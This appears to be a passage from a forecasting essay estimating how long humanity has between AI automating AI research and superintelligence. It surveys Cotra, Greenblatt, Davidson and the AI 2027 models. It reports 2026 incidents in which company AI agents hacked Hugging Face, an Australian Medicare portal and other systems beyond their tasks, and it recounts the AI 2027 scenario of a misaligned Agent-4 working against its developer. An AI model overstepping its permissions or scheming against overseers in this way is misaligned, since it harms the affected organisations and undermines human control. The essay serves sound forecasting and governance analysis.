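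Adequacy has a serious drawback as an opening milestone because nobody is likely to notice when AI reaches it. To find out, a company would have to stop its researchers from working and leave thousands of AI agents to carry on alone, and no company would do this when AI could barely manage. Cotra thought the agents of early 2026 would probably get stuck within weeks. But she could also imagine them slowly advancing the field over several years while writing a lot of terrible code, and she wouldn't have been very surprised to learn that AI had already reached adequacy.

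What Cotra calls crunch time begins even later, when AI has fully or almost fully automated research at the leading company. Progress that people had expected to take 10 or 20 years might then take one or two years, or even six months. She thinks that by default there might be about 12 months between that point and a superintelligence that nobody can control, but she also mentions 6 and 18 months as possibilities.

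Her plan for crunch time is to move as much AI labour as possible away from building better AI and into protective work, such as alignment research, fixing software vulnerabilities and defending against new diseases. It requires at least six months to a year in which AI is good enough to help a great deal but people can still control it. The plan would fail if AI went from useful to superintelligent within days or weeks, because people might not notice in time. It could also fail if AI were brilliant at AI research but poor at everything else, because people would know that time was running out and have nothing useful to ask the AI to do.

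Even if all of this goes well, Cotra thinks 12 months is too short, and she hopes companies will pause before the explosion begins. Some protective work, such as stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, also has to start much earlier because it requires physical production, which AI may not speed up much at first. Crunch time is too late to open the window for this work, so a milestone such as AI doing 20% of AI research is more useful, even though it's harder to observe.

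### Greenblatt's forecast for parity

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt gave his own dates for parity. SWE stands for software engineering. He counts parity as reached if the leading AI company would lose more by going back to the AI of 2020 than by firing everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research. He put a 30% chance on this by the end of 2028. The table compares his medians with Cotra's, which he reports in the same post.

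| Milestone | Greenblatt's median | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in AI research | Early 2031 | Early 2030 |
| Parity in producing AI, from mines and chip factories to power plants | Late 2034 | Mid-2032 |

Greenblatt's production milestone is somewhat harder than Cotra's because it also requires AI to match people at winning wars. That may partly explain the larger gap in the bottom row.

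Greenblatt uses "full automation" for the point at which firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%, so the term still allows for a small human contribution. He put the probability of reaching that point by the end of 2028 at about 26%. This is only about 4 percentage points lower than his probability for parity, which suggests that he expects AI to move quickly from parity to full automation. Cotra's predictions for 2026 used a limit of 25% instead of 5%, a milestone that she places somewhat beyond parity. An automatically generated summary of those predictions on the Effective Altruism Forum gives her a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research by 2026.

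Greenblatt had recently almost doubled his estimate for full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15%, after new models beat his expectations twice in a row and he watched AI complete large programming projects on its own. He calls his numbers unstable and says they moved moderately in the week before he published. A reader noticed that he gave the Automated Coder (AC) a higher probability than parity in every year, and wondered whether parity should be the more likely of the two. Greenblatt's order makes sense if the slow part of research is choosing experiments and interpreting results, because a company could then hand over all its coding and still depend more on its remaining researchers than on its AI.

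Greenblatt's post also shows why subtracting one median from another exaggerates a window. His median date for "top-expert-dominating AI", which would beat the best human experts at any work they can do remotely, is about 3.5 years after his median for parity. But his median for the time between the two, if parity arrives before 2035, is only about 1.75 years. Each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and those chances add up, pushing the later median further out. He also thinks that if parity comes early, the next step will probably come quickly.

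### Has AI already opened the window?

Whether the window has opened depends on which opening milestone one chooses. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own at the key stages of training, so crunch time has not started by Cotra's definition. Parity also looks some way off. But there is a decent case that AI has already passed the 20% mark in AI research, where Davidson's longer window begins.

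The case comes from using Davidson's formula in reverse, to estimate AI's share of research tasks from the speed-up it causes. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, then AI accounts for a speed-up of about 1.72 times (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). Davidson's limits then imply that AI was doing between 17% and 42% of the research tasks. His own guesses, a speed-up of 1.3 times for 20% of tasks and 1.8 times for 40%, put the share a little under 40%.

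Kwa's disputed estimate of 2.5 for coding agents implies between 26% and 60%, but the argument shouldn't rest on it alone. The METR figure is probably a little low as a measure of AI's total help, because AI was already helping before October 2025.

METR wasn't sure of the 80%, and at half that share the implied range would be about 10% to 26%. The formula also assumes that AI takes over whole tasks. If AI mostly makes people faster at tasks they still have to plan and check, research can speed up without AI automating much of it. A better measure for this purpose is the share of code changes that AI both wrote and reviewed, with people mostly absent from both steps. Cotra told 80,000 Hours she would like companies to publish this share. She sees it as a sign of how much companies trust AI to make decisions, and she thinks that requiring people to approve everything would limit how fast progress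 could go. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of merged code measures only how much AI wrote.

In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt found that AI in early 2026 was extremely good at programming tasks that it could easily check and that needed no new ideas. It can write its own tests and keep trying until the work passes, so its mistakes rarely ruin the result. He guessed that AI could complete half of such tasks even when they would take a person between a month and several years. In two of his own trials, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on very large software projects after he had spent an hour or two writing instructions.

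Most AI research isn't like this. Experiments cost a lot to run, and people need judgement to choose them, set them up and interpret them. Greenblatt listed some exceptions, including fast versions of exactly specified experiments, internal research tools and tests of different prompts. When he asked AI to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised heavily, it made as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a bit over a week. It was poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and it wasted a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish. AI did better on small, fairly simple safety projects, where it could handle chunks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks.

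This unevenness fits Davidson's argument for a long window, in which AI can do a good share of the tasks long before it can do the rest. Greenblatt thought that AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks, and that matching the best human experts would take at least several years at the current rate. But he also thought that a lot of progress comes from fairly routine research, which fast workers with mediocre judgement could speed up a great deal. AI might become like these workers if its judgement improves somewhat, with people supplying the ideas. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he had earlier forecast that AI would perhaps double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies by early 2027. The effect on research as a whole would be smaller, because engineering is only part of it.

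This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' view in September 2026 that AI's productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion. AI can do a fifth of the research and speed it up noticeably without causing an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

If AI did pass 20% of AI research around the start of 2026, Davidson's odds imply a 30% chance that AI could do all of it by the start of 2029, with a median around the start of 2031. Greenblatt, working from different evidence, gave full automation about a 26% chance by the end of 2028 and put his median for parity, an easier milestone, in early 2031. The two forecasts agree more closely than their reliability warrants. Davidson's odds are three years old and he called them "not robust", the opening date could easily be wrong by a year, and the forecasts aren't fully independent, since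 Greenblatt took his definition of parity from Cotra, who had commented on Davidson's report. Still, these numbers give little support to the claim that the window is only about to open.

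## Opening the window when governments or the public notice

AI could pass every milestone described so far without governments or the public noticing. The window could instead open on the awareness date, which would give the usable window directly.

The awareness date depends on the group. For the developer, it is the day the company learns what its system can do. For the government, it is the day officials who could act on that information learn it, and for the public, it is the day the news reaches people in general. These dates can be months apart. A single government can also have several, since a president's advisers may get a briefing long before the legislature hears anything.

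### Why awareness lags behind capability

Companies use new systems themselves before they sell them. In *AI 2027* (2025), the scenario that accompanies Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, the fictional company OpenBrain agrees to share its models with Britain's AI testing institute before deploying them. But OpenBrain counts only release to outside customers as deployment, so the institute has no access to the models that are speeding up the company's own research. Real laws and agreements would also fail to cover internal use if their duties began at release.

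Secrecy adds to the delay, sometimes for good reasons. In the scenario, China has a spy inside OpenBrain, so the company's contract with the US Defense Department requires security clearances for everyone who works on its models. OpenBrain also sidelines or fires staff who sympathise with AI safety, for fear they will blow the whistle. The President and his advisers know more than anyone else outside the company, so they too are keeping the secret.

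Testing takes time even when nobody is hiding anything. In the scenario, people at OpenBrain need several days to check what its Agent-3 system does in one day, and outside evaluators get the public version only a week before release. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic's models took 11 weeks. By September 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. If that pace could last, the findings of an 11-week study would be about a decade of ordinary progress out of date when published.

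Finally, people can see the evidence and not believe it. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest system is working against the company, but the detection tools also raise false alarms, and the leadership treats the evidence as circumstantial. Officials outside the company underestimate the pace of progress, partly because few of them have used the best models and partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. More disclosure would help with their lack of exposure to the best models but might do little to make superintelligence seem real to them.

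### The public's two months in AI 2027

In the scenario, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027. The misaligned system, Agent-4, appears in September, and the public first hears of it in October, when a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, superintelligence arrives in December.

| Who learns what | Month in 2027 | Months until superintelligence |
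|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain has a superhuman coder | March | 9 |
| The President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3 | May | 7 |
| The public can use a smaller Agent-3, and OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI | July | 5 |
| The White House grasps that AI now dominates AI research | August | 4 |
| OpenBrain's safety team warns colleagues about Agent-4 | September | 3 |
| The public, Congress and US allies learn about Agent-4 | October | 2 |

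The window lasts nine months if it opens with the superhuman coder and two months if it opens with the leak. If public awareness opens the window, the date also depends on what people have to notice. They could have known in July that human-level AI existed, but they had no evidence until October that a company had lost control of one of its systems.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast for superintelligence is April 2028, later than the scenario's date. If the windows close then, they last 13 months and 6 months. With either closing date, the public loses seven months by becoming aware late. That is about half of the 13-month window and more than three-quarters of the equivalent window under the scenario's date.

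Within those two months of the story, Congress subpoenas company executives and administration officials, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and the White House sets up a committee to run OpenBrain jointly with its management. The committee hears the case for shutting down Agent-4, and the scenario splits at this point into a race ending and a slowdown ending. So the public finds out before the most important decision, but far too late for legislation.

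The leak date is the weakest part of the calculation. The capability dates come from a forecasting model, but the leak is a plot event whose timing depends on one employee. Without the whistleblower, the public might have had no window at all. The scenario's writers explored many other versions of events and say they aren't particularly attached to this one.

### Davidson's wake-up

Tom Davidson's takeoff model also includes a "wake-up" point, which comes when AI has automated about 6% of cognitive tasks. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a summary published with the model, describes this as the time when people recognise AI's economic potential and begin investing more.

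The reasoning is about profit. When Davidson wrote, the world invested tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, while he thought that systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions to the economy, and probably hundreds of trillions. He expected investment to start growing faster by the time AI was producing that much value, and probably much sooner, after impressive demonstrations. He guessed that from then on the world's supply of AI chips would grow by about 22% a year, spending on chip research would grow by 17% a year instead of 5%, and companies would increase the largest training run's share of the world's chips about tenfold every two years until it could rise no further.

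In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson counts powerful governments and militaries among those who wake up, alongside the leaders of large technology companies, and he mentions AI's strategic value as well as its economic value. In the model, however, waking up only increases investment, and no official notices a danger and slows anything down.

This makes wake-up a poor stand-in for political awareness when choosing where to open the window. Investors who notice AI bring 100%-AI closer, while a government that notices a danger might postpone it.

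The wake-up date is also sensitive to assumptions about AGI. Davidson's model estimates how much training AI needs to do 5% or 10% of tasks from the gap between 20% and 100%. Suppose someone raises Davidson's estimate of the training AGI needs by a factor of 1,000 but keeps his estimate for 20%-AI. The model then cuts the training needed for 5% of tasks by a factor of about 12 and moves wake-up about two and a half years earlier, even though the person's beliefs about the easy tasks haven't changed.

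Davidson discusses people noticing danger separately, under the heading of warning shots. He asks how long before the point of no return there will be clear evidence of AI risk, such as a misaligned system caught seeking power. On this view, a fairly modest incident three years before the point of no return could be more useful than a shocking one three weeks before it. In a faster takeoff there is less time to respond, and he expects fewer people to be paying attention.

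He also suggests a window that opens with AI that makes more than 30% of world leaders realise that AI will be transformative, and closes with AI that gives its controller a decisive strategic advantage. He never estimated its length, because his framework has no straightforward way to convert leaders' beliefs into a level of automation.

The opening would also be hard to measure. With one leader for each of the 193 members of the United Nations, 58 leaders would have to realise it, and someone would have to decide what counts as realising. Davidson thought governments and investors already knew AI was strategically important but were acting as if they greatly underestimated it. A date based on speeches would therefore be earlier than one based on budgets.

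### How long disclosure took in 2026

Several AI companies' agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. The dates of these security incidents give some idea of how long news takes to get from an AI company's systems to the outside world, though none of the incidents marks a capability milestone.

The best-known incident is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack began on the weekend of 11 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company didn't know who was responsible.

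OpenAI didn't know either. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, it was investigating a break-in on its own network on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had come across. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July.

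The public therefore knew about the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its own models had carried it out. OpenAI did have hints some weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* adds that the models seem to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them. A company can have the evidence in its logs for weeks without anyone putting it together, so it isn't obvious which day should count as the developer's awareness date.

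People also knew that something had happened before they knew exactly what. On 29 July, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, was still listing what remained unknown. Hugging Face had added a detailed timeline on 27 July, and on 30 July it corrected its account of other organisations' role, as Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

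An earlier break-in took much longer to become public. An OpenAI agent assigned to research public medical spending hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government later released. The dates below are in Australian time; in US time, the break-in happened on 18 June.

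| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability, tells Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
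| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the break-in | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of agent test and training runs, which helps explain the first delay. The further four weeks before the email are harder to explain. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The government's own systems hadn't detected the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would look into that as well.

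Two other cases have less exact dates. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Axios points out that Anthropic and Meta disclosed such incidents only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a security test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, and Google confirmed it in September.

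| Incident | Time from event to public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, the attack itself | 5 days |
| Hugging Face, OpenAI's responsibility | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 97 days |
| Anthropic's tests, counting from the earliest | 3 to 4 months |
| Google's test | 3 to 5 months |

The Hugging Face lag was short because the victim detected the attack and announced it. In the Medicare case the victim noticed nothing, so everyone had to wait for the developer to report it. A capability milestone, such as an AI system taking over a company's research, has no outside victim who would find strange traffic on their servers, so the lags of three months or more are probably the better guide.

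Lags may be shorter for capabilities, though, because companies have more reason to announce powerful models, which attract customers and investors, than break-ins, which embarrass them. In AI 2027, OpenBrain announces AGI four months after it has a superhuman coder, partly to fend off its rivals. But this incentive doesn't shorten the lag when a company would rather keep a system to itself, which is the situation that matters most for the window.

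A lag like Medicare's would use up a large share of the shorter windows. Subtracting 97 days from the scenario's nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence leaves about six months. Subtracting them from Kokotajlo and Lifland's four-month median for the time from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher leaves less than four weeks.

### Have governments noticed?

Australia is a good test because the documents show what officials thought as they learned more. On 15 September Services Australia rated the incident as low impact. On 18 September a briefing for the responsible minister repeated that rating and said the break-in had no regulatory implications. On 23 September, in New York, Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced a taskforce. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, addressed the UN Security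 Council the same day.

The facts of the break-in had barely changed that week, but new people had read about them and interpreted them differently. The agency's cybersecurity staff had treated it as a software flaw to fix. They told the AI Safety Institute only after someone in the minister's office asked whether they had and said people would want to know when the institute was told. Australia's awareness date could reasonably be 10, 11, 15, 19 or 24 September. Two weeks hardly matter in a window of several years, but they are a quarter of the public's window in AI 2027.

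Some people would want to open the window at awareness because legislators can't respond to a capability they haven't heard of, however dangerous it is. The break-in had no political effect between June and September. Once it was public, the government ordered a rapid review, and in October an Australian inquiry questioned OpenAI, which admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By late November the government had a stronger case for the AI safety legislation it plans to introduce in 2027.

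But the same response shows how slowly political action follows awareness. If the government introduces its bill in 2027, that will be 3 to 15 months after the prime minister's office found out, and the bill would still have to pass and take effect. If the public learned about Agent-4 two months before superintelligence, it would not get a law in time, and if it learned afterwards, there would be no usable window.

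Australia's politicians learned that AI agents can hack into government websites and that a company may take months to disclose it. That is different from learning that AI does a fifth of AI research, or is about to do all of it. A government could pass strict rules on rogue agents without having thought about research automation. The events of 2026 are therefore decent evidence that governments have noticed AI agents misbehaving, but weak evidence that they have noticed the feedback loop in AI research.

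Polls could help date public awareness more precisely. In the AI 2027 scenario, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027, and a real monthly poll could show when that share was reached. The result would still combine different worries, since people in the scenario fear losing their jobs as well as losing control of AI. An awareness date is more useful if it specifies who learned what, such as the day a national AI safety institute receives test results showing that a company's AI can replace its coding staff.

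Reporting laws could bring that date forward, but the Medicare case suggests they would remove only part of the delay. The prime minister's office found out 92 days after the break-in. At least 29 of those days passed after OpenAI had recorded the incident, and a duty to report immediately would have saved them. Another nine passed within the government. The remaining days, up to 54, passed before OpenAI had recorded anything, and a reporting deadline doesn't help until the company has looked for incidents.

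## Closing the window at superhuman researchers or superintelligence

Estimating the window requires an event that closes it as well as one that opens it. Two obvious candidates in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast are the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), after which a company no longer needs people to do its AI research, and artificial superintelligence (ASI). The forecast also dates a milestone between them, the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), so it gives several windows from one set of assumptions.

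### Turning research years into calendar months

Kokotajlo and Lifland first ask how long each step would take if people did all the research. They imagine a company that has just built a superhuman coder (SC) but can't use it to speed up research, and whose staff and computing power don't grow. Their median estimates are 4 years from SC to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 19 years from SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 95 years from SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

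They then estimate the progress multiplier at each milestone: 5 at SC, 25 at SAR, 250 at SIAR and 2,000 at ASI. The multiplier climbs during each step, so the calendar time lies somewhere between two simple divisions. Four years of human research would take nearly 10 months at a multiplier of 5 and about 2 months at 25. If the multiplier grows by the same percentage with every equal step of progress, then

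calendar years = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) ÷ ln(m₂/m₁)

where H is the human-only time in years, and m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers at the start and end of the step. The results come very close to the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation.

| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier | Formula | Simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | 0.3 years (about 4 months) |
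| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 0.3 years (about 4 months) |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 0.16 years (about 2 months) |

The formula gives a slightly high figure for the first step because it ignores the 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR. Altogether, 118 years of human research fits into less than a year. About four-fifths of that research is in the last step, which takes the least calendar time.

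### The windows in AI 2027

The forecast assumes a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027. Its median dates for the later milestones are July 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), November 2027 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and April 2028 for artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the scenario, these three arrive in August, November and December 2027. Any two of the four milestones can mark the start and end of the window.

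| Window | Between the median dates | In the story |
|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 months | 5 months |
| SC to SIAR | 8 months | 8 months |
| SC to ASI | 13 months | 9 months |
| SAR to SIAR | 4 months | 3 months |
| SAR to ASI | 9 months | 4 months |
| SIAR to ASI | 5 months | 1 month |

The columns differ because Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting the forecast after they settled the plot. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that making the story's takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have taken a lot of rewriting. As a result, people can cite AI 2027 for either nine months or four months between SAR and ASI.

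The median date for ASI is also 13 months after the median date for SC, while the three simulated steps add up to only about 9 months. Long delays in some simulations push the median date for ASI back.

Those delays show up in the 80% ranges, which widen enormously with each milestone.

| Window from SC to | Short end | Median | Long end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | 0 | 4 months | 12 months |
| SIAR | 2 months | 8 months | About 7 years |
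| ASI | 3 months | 13 months | More than 73 years |

The 80% range for SAR starts at zero because its lower end is the 10th percentile, and Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% probability to there being no gap. The range for ASI runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

The professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected a slower start. Four of them gave a median of 0.55 years from SC to SAR (range 0 to 2.1), which puts SAR in October 2027. Three of them also estimated the step from SAR to SIAR, assuming SAR arrives in 2027. They thought humans without AI would need 11.5 years for this step, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but expected it to take one calendar year rather than 0.3. They must therefore expect AI to speed up research much less than Kokotajlo and Lifland do.

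### Where the inputs come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the 4 years by considering several cases. They gave a 15% chance to no gap and 25% to the SC lacking skills that people could teach it in about 2 years, using new training environments but no extra computing power. They gave 30% to missing skills that would take much more computing power to train and another 30% to a gap that only new science could close, and guessed that either would take about 5 years to fix. They expected a delay of years rather than decades because researchers had got past many similar barriers in the previous decade.

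The 19-year estimate is based on the assumption of diminishing returns, where each doubling of all the research done so far improves AI's research ability by the same factor. Suppose the field has put in 10 years of research when AI matches the company's median researcher, and needs 5 more to reach SAR. The total has then grown by a factor of 1.5. By definition, SIAR is twice as far above the top researcher as the top researcher is above the median, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to 33.75, which is about 19 more years of work.

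The result is sensitive to small changes in these guesses. If the step from median researcher to SAR took 10 years instead of 5, the same reasoning would give 60 years instead of 19, and the calendar time from SAR to SIAR would rise from under 4 months to about 11 months.

For the last step, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that ASI is about one and a half such jumps beyond SIAR, with a range from 0.3 to 7.5 jumps. Because the effort compounds with every jump, humans working alone could take anywhere from 2.4 years to a million years. They thought the upper figure was probably too high.

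The multipliers are even less reliable. Kokotajlo and Lifland got the 5 for SC by listing the ways fast, cheap coding would help research and multiplying the speed-ups. The same method gave 417 for SAR, which they found implausible. Two other methods, based on surveys of AI researchers, gave 26 and 24, and they settled on 25.

They took the match between 26 and 24 as encouraging, but both methods include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best one. The surveys were also tiny. One important input, that a researcher with a tenth of the computing power would work at 40% of normal speed, was adjusted down from the result of a poll of six people.

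An error in the estimate of 25 for SAR's multiplier affects every later step, because the later multipliers build on it. One method of estimating SAR's multiplier gave 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139. If SIAR's multiplier stays at ten times SAR's, the step from SAR to SIAR takes about 11 months with a SAR multiplier of 8 and less than three weeks with 139. The simulation used a single value for each multiplier, so the published ranges, though very wide, leave out this uncertainty.

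Some critics doubt that multipliers this large are possible. They argue that if a tenth of researchers' time goes on something AI can't speed up, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that AI can also choose better experiments. Even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed that part up, the pace of progress could still more than double if the experiments were much more informative. This answer works only if AI can become far better than people at choosing experiments, which is the main question in the model that AI Futures built next.

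### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025, AI Futures replaced the takeoff forecast with one model that covers the whole period from today's systems to superintelligence. The first of its three stages ends at the Automated Coder (AC). In the second, which ends at the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the company has automated its coding but still needs people to decide what to try. In the third, AI does all the research until it gets close to the limits of intelligence.

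Research taste, which means skill at setting research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, matters most after AC. According to the AXRP interview, if a researcher's taste is five times better, each unit of computing power spent on experiments yields five times as much. The gains from better coding level off sooner because the company has limited computing power for experiments. Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research by a factor of only about 15 in the model.

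Two numbers decide whether progress would keep accelerating on improvements in taste alone. The first, β, measures how much harder ideas get to find. For software to become ten times more efficient, all the research done so far has to grow by a factor of 10^β. The second, m, measures how much the better software improves AI's taste, which goes up by a factor of 10^m. If m is larger than β, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. AI Futures call this a taste-only singularity. The ratio of one doubling time to the one before is

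b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With Lifland's median values, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. A tenfold gain in software then requires about 2.1 times as much total research, but makes taste only about 1.8 times better. That makes b about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. With the parameters behind AI 2027, b is about 0.7.

If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings (a speed-up of about a thousand times) would take about 10 months with b at 0.7 but six and a half years with b at 1.2. In 38% of Lifland's simulations b is below 1, and in 17% it is at least as low as in AI 2027.

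The real takeoff could still be quick when b is above 1, because the formula holds computing power fixed, while in the full model the company keeps adding chips and better coding continues to help a little. Growing computing power also makes the results less extreme. The older forecast gave a lot of weight to very fast and extremely slow takeoffs, and the newer model gives less to both. It puts the chance of getting from SC to ASI at least as fast as AI 2027's median at 38%. Accelerating taste also occurs in 38% of simulations, but that is a separate result.

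AI Futures attribute most of the slower median takeoff to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. Hardly anyone had measured this directly, so they estimated it from how fast AI had moved from median to top human performance in other fields and from surveys about how much better the best researchers are than the median. The estimate, m, could easily be wrong, because AI may not acquire research taste as quickly as it acquired other skills. Kokotajlo said he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on when AC would arrive.

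### How long from AC to superintelligence

Lifland ran the model with his own parameters and then adjusted the results by judgement.

| Time from AC to ASI | Model's output | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He moved the second figure much more than the first. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. These take longer to matter than software improvements do, but over three years they could provide enough extra computing power to reach ASI even if progress in taste slows down. He also expected companies with almost unlimited AI labour to switch to kinds of research that need less computing power.

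The model has another possible closing milestone just short of superintelligence, called top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Such an AI would match or beat leading specialists at nearly every cognitive task. The milestone closely resembles Greenblatt's top-expert-dominating AI. AI Futures' test is whether the AI could fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely, given three months to prepare and a large technology company's resources. The AI doesn't have to do all these jobs at once, since there may not be enough chips to run that many copies.

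In the AXRP interview, before the April 2026 revisions, Lifland gave medians of 1.25 years from AC to TED-AI and 2 years from AC to ASI, with a 20% chance that reaching ASI takes more than about 10 years. His median dates for AC and TED-AI were three years apart, so subtracting one from the other would give a window more than twice as long as his 1.25-year median.

The number of months between TED-AI and ASI depends partly on who counts as the median professional, because ASI is defined relative to that person. AI Futures uses the term for a hypothetical person who is typical of Americans who took the SAT college entrance exam and is trained for the job in question. A different comparison group would change the date of ASI even if the AI systems were the same.

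### Revisions during 2026

The first revision came in February, when Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable parts of the scenario were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the takeoff the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, more data had raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario's nine months from SC to ASI would take about 14 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 12 months at 75%.

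A slow approach to full coding automation needn't lead to an equally slow takeoff afterwards, though the stretching relies on that assumption. The pace depends mostly on people and chips before automation, and on how good AI gets at research after it. AI 2027 could be too optimistic about the pace before automation but roughly right about the pace after it.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the forecasting model itself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better software, which makes the takeoff somewhat slower. Lifland also raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves, which makes the takeoff faster, after seeing an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. Its preliminary results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts at research taste on tasks where the evaluators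 could verify the answers. Much of research taste concerns questions with no quick answer, so this is only modest evidence for faster progress.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also records the adjustments Brendan Halstead made to the takeoff from AC to TED-AI. Like Lifland, he thought the model gave too much weight to long takeoffs because it leaves out faster chip production. So he picked a maximum length at random for each simulation, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also worried that research might contain unmodelled bottlenecks, so he set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations. These limits are plainly guesses, but they affect how long the window lasts. In the simulations with a minimum, it can't be shorter than six months, however good AI gets at research.

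*The future of AI*, a July report by the research organisation Epoch AI, which forecasts AI progress, argues that limits on parallel work could also delay an explosion, even after AI has automated research. Ten thousand AI researchers can't run a series of experiments all at once if each one uses the results of the last. Kokotajlo had said in December that he wanted to think more about this kind of bottleneck, because the model assumes that computing power for experiments will be the main constraint.

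Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) most recently revised their dates on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, 5 months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on that measure. All of the forecasters now expected SAR in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

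Measured from the day of that update, a window that closes at SAR would last between two and fourteen months. The forecast is much less informative about a window that opens at AC, because faster progress may bring AC forward as well. It also relies heavily on one company's acceleration. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and Lifland and colleagues warned that their hurried modelling might contain errors, though they doubted these would change the main conclusion.

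In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thought SAR in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not. Barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028. He also argued that people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying how fast they were moving.

### Years of progress squeezed into one

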